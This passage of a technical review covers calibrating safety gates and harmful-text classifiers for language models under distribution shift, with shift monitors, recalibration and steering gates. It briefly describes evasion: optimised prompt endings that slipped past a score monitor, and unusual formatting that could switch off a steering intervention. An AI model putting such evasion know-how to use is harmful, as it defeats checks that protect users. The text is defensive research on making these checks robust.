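The bound is often useless for a gate. Suppose the service starts adding the current year to a hidden instruction in every prompt. Each January, the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones, so the distance is 1 and the bound on the rate is 105%, even if the scores have hardly changed. Barber and colleagues get a tighter bound by measuring the distance between scores instead of whole inputs, since a score discards most of the differences that don't matter. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens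 it further with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This suits a gate because the share of scores above a threshold is one minus the cumulative distribution at that threshold.

Even the tighter versions require the developer to know the distance. Correia and Louizos call estimating total variation from samples impractical. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easier to estimate, but the developer needs a sample of new harmless requests, and with that sample they could count how often the gate opens. Certifying a 0.1% cap by counting takes about 3,000 harmless requests if none opens the gate, whereas estimating the distance to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million.

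A shift in the inputs weakens a strict cap proportionally more than a loose one, because the bound adds the distance to the cap. If one harmless request in 100 is of a new type, a 5% cap becomes 6%, which most developers could accept, but a 0.1% cap becomes 1.1%, 11 times the original limit. The bound is mainly useful for showing that a small shift can't greatly weaken a loose guarantee.

### Failure in one group without any change

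As the mathematics questions showed, one group can have a very high error rate even when the cap on the average holds and the traffic never changes. Suppose a tenth of harmless requests are in one language, and the gate opens on half of those and on no other harmless requests. The average rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but all of the roughly 50,000 false interventions per million harmless requests affect speakers of that language.

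Averages hide this in ordinary evaluations too. In *PIDS-Bench*, a single score across domains hid two problems: one detector missed many more attacks in text about code, and another wrongly flagged more harmless legal text.

Such a gate is also fragile because its overall rate depends on the mix of users. If the language grows from 10% to 30% of harmless traffic, the overall rate rises from 5% to 15%, even though its rate within each language stays the same.

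Ideally, the cap would hold for each individual request, but Vovk's theorem shows that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. The calibration set almost never contains the exact request that arrives next, so the data cannot rule out that this request behaves differently from its neighbours. With a 5% cap, a gate with this guarantee would catch at most 5% of harmful requests, no better than opening at random. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives a similar impossibility result in a different way.

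In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee, an error rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the inputs. A crude way to get this is to cap the average error rate at 0.5%, because any group that large with an error rate above 5% would push the average over the cap by itself. They prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better if the guarantee must cover every possible group of that size. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with means 2 standard deviations apart, lowering the cap from 5% to 0.5% cuts the share of harmful requests caught from 64% to 28%.

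The practical remedy is to limit the guarantee to groups the developer has named in advance. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests this is perhaps the simplest way to relax the impossible goal. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes that calibrating separately on each group achieves this narrower guarantee when the groups don't overlap.

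Separate thresholds also protect against a changing mix of languages, because if every language stays under 5%, so does any mix of them. But ten languages and 20 topics already make 200 groups, which together need about 60,000 harmless examples for a 1% cap at 95% confidence. The method also doesn't protect groups that nobody thought to list, and new kinds of requests usually belong to such groups.

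### When the score itself gets worse

So far the harm came from a threshold in the wrong place. A shift can also damage the ranking, and then no threshold works well. The comparison with a perfect ranking by Rabanser and Papernot, mentioned earlier, measures this. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs and decides a fraction $c$ of them, a perfect ranking would reach an accuracy of $\min(1, a/c)$. The selective-classification gap is the shortfall from that:

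$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{accuracy on the decided inputs}$$

A classifier that is right 80% of the time could in principle abstain on half of its inputs, including all those it would get wrong, and make no mistakes on the other half. If its accuracy on that other half is 92%, it falls 8 percentage points short of this ideal.

They trace the gap to five sources: labels that the input doesn't determine, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Their bound on the shift term is the largest difference between the old and new averages of any function in a chosen class. Total variation is the special case that allows every function with values between 0 and 1, so developers face the same difficulty in estimating this bound.

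To test the effect of shift, they sheared, rotated and moved "two moons", an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. They also corrupted photographs with increasing severity, and tested a cancer detector on slides from a different hospital in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. The gap widened as the shifts grew stronger. Because the benchmark allows for lower overall accuracy, the wider gap suggests that the confidence scores had also become worse at picking out the easy cases.

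Doku found something similar with classifiers trained to recognise "exceptional" cases that call for an intervention, which is close to what a gate does. Their AUROC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on shifted film ratings. The definition of an exception came from an earlier model's errors, which didn't recur in the same places.

### Certified abstention under shift

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested how often a certified error limit survives a shift. A language model chose from a list of options and withheld its answer when a learned risk score was too high. Fixed-sequence testing set the threshold, with a target of at most 10% errors among the answers given, at 90% confidence. They then tried nine shifted environments, including bank queries with 77 possible intents, news with a lopsided mix of topics, and familiar questions with reworded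 or reordered options. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests:

| Rule for answering | Qwen3-0.6B: tests over 10% | Inputs answered | Qwen3-4B: tests over 10% | Inputs answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Conformal set with a single option | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33% | 6 | 60% |
| SHIFT-JEV, stricter of two thresholds | 3 | 33% | 2 | 53% |

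The last rule uses the lower of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on two deliberately different tasks. It looks best, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after seeing the results and say it needs confirmation. The conformal sets did badly partly because their guarantee is for all sets taken together, not for single-option sets alone.

The counts are rough because the tests share questions and one training run accounts for five of SHIFT-JEV's six failures on the larger model. An unlucky threshold may explain the failures as much as the shifts do. Still, no rule that answered a useful share of inputs avoided all failures. On the bank queries and a set of financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident. When the testers deleted the correct option from familiar questions, every answer was wrong,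 yet SHIFT-JEV withheld only about 40% of them.

With a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV had no failures on either model, but this means little because in five of the six runs it certified no threshold and answered nothing, even on data like the calibration set. The tests used only 60 to 350 answered calibration examples, so passing required an observed error rate below about 2% to 3%. In four of those runs, no candidate threshold met this requirement. In the fifth, the strictest candidate failed, which ended the sequence before it reached later candidates that would have passed.

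A refusal gate with no certified threshold never intervenes, so it makes no false interventions but also stops none of the 1,000 harmful requests. Developers should therefore read the violation count alongside the share of harmful requests that the gate still catches. Saeed and colleagues also state that certification offers no guarantee for shifts absent from the calibration data, so they report measured failures for those shifts.

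## Detecting the change and recalibrating

A conformal threshold stays the same when the traffic changes, so a developer has to check for changes separately. Labels arrive late, if at all, but the gate's scores are available immediately, so a monitor can compare recent scores with older ones.

### Watching the scores

The sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the distance mentioned earlier, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The developer stores a reference sample of scores from normal traffic, keeps the most recent $w$ scores in a window, and after each request computes

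$$D = \sup_x \left| F_{\text{window}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|.$$

If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.3 but only 55% of the last 100 scores are, $D$ is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold. Because the monitor checks after every request, the developer records the largest $D$ in each of many runs on unchanged traffic and sets the threshold near the top of those values.

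*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this monitor on four classifiers of harmful text: two small ones, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. A detection counted only if the monitor raised its alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of the streams, and all the failures were false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

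Real changes will usually be harder to detect than those in these streams, where the traffic switched all at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When Leong simulated a change in only part of the traffic, the monitor caught it in 80% of streams only once that part reached 20%. A wave of attacks that raised harmful requests from 0.1% to 1% of traffic would almost certainly go unnoticed. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time, caught a change in 4% of the traffic after about 930 prompts. But on mixed harmless traffic, one run of CUSUM raised false alarms in nearly every stream while another run was hardly affected, and Leong did not find out why.

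The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor also did worse on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including computer code and creative writing. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%.

An alarm shows only that the scores have changed. The gate may be as accurate as before, for example if an increase in creative writing shifts the scores without pushing any of them over the gate's threshold. The gate can also get much worse without an alarm. In the earlier example where a tenth of harmless traffic becomes a type that always opens the gate, the false-intervention rate nearly triples. But that change alone moves $D$ by at most 0.1, which is below the alarm thresholds of 0.19 and 0.29 that Leong reports for one classifier. Leong also tested 22 harmful prompts with endings optimised to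 get low scores from DeBERTa. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because most of their scores looked just like those of harmless prompts.

A developer should also count how often the gate opens, which requires no labels. In the example with the new type of harmless traffic, openings would rise from about 50 to about 145 per 1,000 requests, an increase that is easy to notice. Because false openings can't outnumber all openings, the count also gives an upper limit on false interventions, but not on missed harmful requests.

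### Reweighting the calibration set

After a change, the developer can label a new calibration set or try to adapt the old one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapt it by giving more weight to the examples that have become more common. Let $w(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. For a new request $x$, the weights of calibration request $i$ and of the new request itself are

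$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration requests above it and the new request have a total weight of at most $\alpha$. If all the weights are equal, this is the standard conformal threshold.

Suppose that 20 of 199 harmless calibration requests are mathematics questions, that these have the highest scores, and that mathematics grows from 10% to 30% of harmless traffic. Each mathematics question now has a weight of 3 before scaling, and every other request has a weight of about 0.78. With a 5% cap, the ordinary recipe leaves nine mathematics questions above the threshold. The weighted recipe raises the threshold, leaving two above it when the new request is a mathematics question and three when it isn't.

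Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds again, provided the ratio is known and only the mix of inputs has changed, so that any given input is as likely to have each label as before. They tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratio brought the figure back to 90.8%, but the results varied more between trials because uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is

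$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which gives about 138 for the 199 requests above.

A large ratio can weaken a guarantee more when the guarantee is for the particular threshold in use. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare group of inputs becomes about 21 times as common. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller. No weighting can account for a kind of request that never appeared in the old traffic.

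In practice the developer has to estimate the ratio, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Leong did this using each safety classifier's internal activations, which have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and limited the ratios to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, old and new inputs were perfectly separable. Every calibration example therefore looked impossible in the new traffic and got the minimum weight of 0.1. Since equal weights are the same as no weights, the method did almost nothing. The table shows the results for known jailbreaks, with a target of 90% conformal coverage:

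| Classifier | Before the change | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective examples out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | 88 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 300 |

The effective number of examples is misleading here, because a perfect 300 means that the weighting has failed.

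Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratio raised coverage to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. At 64 dimensions the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and at 128 they collapsed for both. This is only a partial repair. Leong measured the improvement on only this kind of shift and did not measure how many of the prediction sets contained both labels. If most did, a gate using them would escalate most requests. The calibration examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, and the theorem would not apply even with exact ratios.

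The collapse can happen without any real shift. When Leong split one set of harmless prompts at random, a classifier using Text-Moderation's activations distinguished the halves with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on held-out data. A developer should therefore test the ratio classifier on held-out inputs before using its weights.

When harmful requests are rare, the developer can cap false interventions more simply by taking a random sample of recent traffic, treating it all as harmless, and setting the threshold from that. The few harmful requests in the sample only push the threshold up. In the running example, if the threshold is set so that 1% of all traffic exceeds it, the gate opens on 10,000 requests per million. If 900 of these are harmful, the false-intervention rate is about 0.91%. But this method would be dangerous during an attack. If harmful requests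 grew to 2% of traffic, the gate would still open on only 1% of requests and would miss at least half of the harmful ones.

### Adjusting the level after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference needs no estimate of how the traffic has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the conformal recipe but change its error level $\alpha_t$ after every case:

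$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target and $\gamma$ is the step size. For a cap on false interventions, the developer updates the level only on harmless requests, with $\text{err}_t = 1$ if the gate opened and 0 if it stayed closed. With a 5% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a short run looks like this:

| Harmless request | Level in use | Gate | Next level |
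|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000% | Closed | 5.025% |
| 2 | 5.025% | Open | 4.550% |
| 3 | 4.550% | Open | 4.075% |
| 4 | 4.075% | Closed | 4.100% |
| 5 | 4.100% | Closed | 4.125% |

Each false opening lowers the level as much as 19 correct decisions raise it, so the level stays steady when 1 in 20 harmless requests opens the gate.

The level can't drift far. Below zero, the gate never opens, so there are no false interventions and the level rises again. Above one, the gate opens on everything and the level falls. The total change in the level is $\gamma$ times the difference between the target and actual number of errors, so the number of errors has to stay near the target as well:

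$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $191/T$, so after 20,000 harmless requests the average error rate is within one percentage point of 5%, no matter how the traffic changed.

This method controls only the long-run average error rate. With steady traffic, a gate would meet a 5% target even if it opened on every harmless request for one hour in 20 and on none in the other 19. In tests on stock-market volatility, the method did much better than this worst case, and its error rate over any two-year period stayed within the range expected from independent errors at the target rate. A fixed level failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

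A strict cap can also keep the gate closed for long periods. With a 0.1% target and the same step size, one false opening lowers the level from 0.1% to about −0.4%. The gate then stays closed for about the next 799 harmless requests, and every harmful request in that period gets through. A step 100 times smaller avoids this, but the bound would come within 0.1 percentage points of the target only after about 20 million harmless requests.

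The method also requires feedback after each case on whether the gate was wrong. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this requirement by allowing each case to get a label with only some known probability. It divides the step by that probability, so if one case in ten gets a label, each labelled case counts ten times as much. On stock prices with 10% of the labels, small and medium steps kept coverage near the 90% target, while a large step produced much wider intervals. The paper gives a long-run guarantee, but the result of any finite run also depends on which cases get labels.

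### Why labels are scarce

If "needing intervention" depends only on the request, a person can label the request later whatever the gate did, though labeling is expensive. If it depends on what the model would have written, the gate determines which labels exist. Once the gate opens and steers the response, nobody sees the unsteered response, so nobody knows whether the intervention was necessary.

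Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant to learn whether they reoffend. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that identifying what a detained person would have done if released requires further assumptions.

Recalibrating only on the responses the model wrote without steering makes the gate intervene on more safe responses each time. Suppose a developer caps the false-intervention rate at 5% and later recalibrates on the safe responses that weren't steered. All of these scored below the threshold, because higher scores opened the gate. Setting a new threshold that 5% of them exceed therefore lowers it, and the false-intervention rate rises to 9.75% even if the traffic hasn't changed. A second recalibration raises the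 rate to 14.3%, and by the tenth it is about 43%.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases that people always decide the same way never enter the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them.

### Random holdouts and shadow runs

One solution is to leave the gate closed on a random share of the requests that would have opened it. Every request then has a known chance of getting an unsteered response, and the developer can weight the results accordingly. The developer can also use this holdout to see what users do next. But it deliberately lets some harmful responses through. In the running example, the gate opens on 10,890 requests per million, so a 5% holdout covers about 545 of them, 45 of which are harmful. With the weights used earlier, the holdout gives up 5% of the gate's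 net saving, or about 3,100.

A developer can also run the language model twice on the same request. In a shadow run, the user gets the steered response, and the system generates an unsteered one that only a judge or classifier sees. Doing this each time the intervention acts adds about 1% to the number of responses and exposes no user to harm. The model samples its words at random, so estimating how often it would have answered a request safely without steering takes several shadow runs. A shadow run can't show how the conversation would have continued, and an agent's shadow run needs simulated tools so that it doesn't, for example, send the same email twice.

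If the gate reads the whole response, the developer also needs shadow runs to raise the threshold. After the gate opens, the recorded scores come from steered text, so the developer can't tell whether the unsteered response would have reached the higher threshold.

Neither method finds requests on which the gate wrongly stayed closed. The developer has to look for those in the unsteered traffic, where about one request in 9,900 is a harmful one that the gate missed in the running example. Finding ten by random sampling would take about 99,000 labels. Labelling high-scoring requests more often, and giving each one less weight to compensate, finds most kinds of miss sooner. But a new kind of harmful request may have low scores, so some of the sample should be completely random.

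*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that gets no feedback on its own decisions. For each request, the monitor either decides or obtains the correct label, but not both, as when a probe handles most cases and escalates the rest. It chooses at random which requests to have labelled, and uses the labels to estimate how well each candidate threshold would have done, including the ones it didn't use. It then favours the thresholds that did best.

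The test used prompts with 14 possible labels, 13 of them for kinds of risk. The classifier correctly labeled 79% of ordinary prompts and 59% of prompts with adversarial wording. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method needed somewhat larger prediction sets than adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, to reach the same conformal coverage. But the guarantee is too loose for a strict gate. For a million requests, 32 candidate thresholds and labels for 1% of the requests, it allows coverage to fall 4.7 points below the chosen level. It also assumes that users don't adapt their requests to the monitor's decisions.

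### Closing the gate on unfamiliar inputs

The monitors and recalibration methods above take time to respond to a change. A gate can instead check each input as it arrives and weaken or withhold the intervention if the input's activation is unlike those used to build the intervention. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a gate in its steering method, COBRAS.

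COBRAS starts with activations from examples of desired and undesired behaviour. For the activation $x$ at the end of a new prompt, it computes a support score:

$$\text{support}(x) = \Big(\sum_j a_j K(x, h_j^-)\Big)\Big(\sum_i b_i K(x, h_i^+)\Big), \qquad K(x,h) = e^{-d(x,h)^2/2b_g}$$

Here $h_j^-$ and $h_i^+$ are the undesired and desired examples, $d$ is the angle between two activations, $b_g$ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and $a_j$ and $b_i$ are fitted weights. The score is high only if the prompt is close to examples of both kinds.

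The gate then compares the prompt with a reference set of familiar prompts. Let $r$ be the share of them that have more support than the new prompt. The strength of the intervention is

$$g = \min\left(1, \frac{1-r}{1-p}\right),$$

where $p$ is the percentile at which the gate starts to close. With $p = 0.8$, a prompt at the 80th percentile or below gets the full push, one at the 90th gets half, and one with less support than every reference prompt gets none.

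Dalili and colleagues fitted several steering methods on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and then ran them on mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU). They also built a simpler nearest-neighbour gate, which uses the distance to the 32nd-closest undesired example and can control other steering methods too. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | TruthfulQA: true and informative | GSM8K accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
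|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS, no gate | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS, support gate ($p = 0.8$) | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS, nearest-neighbour gate | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer, no gate | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| SphericalSteer, nearest-neighbour gate | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |

Without a support gate, COBRAS destroyed almost all of the model's ability to do school mathematics. Adding the gate restored that ability and reduced the 25-point gain on TruthfulQA by only about 3 points.

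The gates probably had an easy task, because the GSM8K and MMLU prompts included worked examples and the TruthfulQA prompts did not, so a gate could separate them by format. Two other sets of factual questions used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, and the support gate separated them from it less well. With $p = 0.7$, they still received 50% and 31% of the full push on average, compared with 7% for GSM8K and none for MMLU. With $p = 0.9$, accuracy on one of these sets fell from 67.1% to 60.3%.

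The nearest-neighbour gate was also very sensitive to its settings. Raising its reference distance from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of distances among the undesired examples cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral 7B, the 98th percentile was too strict and lost most of the gain on TruthfulQA. Dalili and colleagues attribute the problem to measuring the reference distances on questions with answers attached, when the gate reads the activation at the end of the question alone. The support gate takes its reference scores from prompts, and its results changed more gradually with its settings.

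### Which default to choose

Closing the gate on unfamiliar inputs protects the model's usefulness. This suits steering for truthfulness or style, where the worst result is the model's ordinary answer. It might have prevented CAST's failure on mathematics. It also suits steering that loosens refusals, because the model keeps its usual caution on untested requests.

For refusal steering, closing the gate leaves unfamiliar harmful requests to the model's own safety training. An attacker could switch off the intervention by deliberately making a request unfamiliar, for example by putting it in a strange format. Even familiar harmful requests may be steered too weakly. With $p = 0.8$, about 16% of requests like those in the reference set would be steered at less than 80% of full strength. In Sheng and colleagues' tests on Llama, a reduction of that size removed nearly all the benefit.

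The costs used earlier give a way to choose. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests are unfamiliar, and that an automated second check costs 0.2 per request and is always right. The table gives the avoidable loss from each default:

| Harmful requests among the 20,000 | Keep the gate closed | Open it on all of them | Escalate all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 19,980 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 19,900 | 4,000 |
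| 500 | 40,000 | 19,500 | 4,000 |

Closing the gate is best only if fewer than about 50 of the unfamiliar requests are harmful, and opening it for all of them is better than closing it only if more than about 247 are. From about 50 to well above 247, escalation is the best default if the service has an automated check that can handle the volume. An imperfect check would narrow that range, and its error rates on familiar requests may not apply to unfamiliar ones. The push may also work less well on unfamiliar activations, which would make opening the gate less attractive.

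The developer doesn't know in advance which row applies, but could estimate this by labelling a random sample of the unfamiliar requests. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 1, 5 or 25 harmful requests, depending on the row. That would be enough to easily distinguish the first row from the last, but not to reliably distinguish the first from the second.
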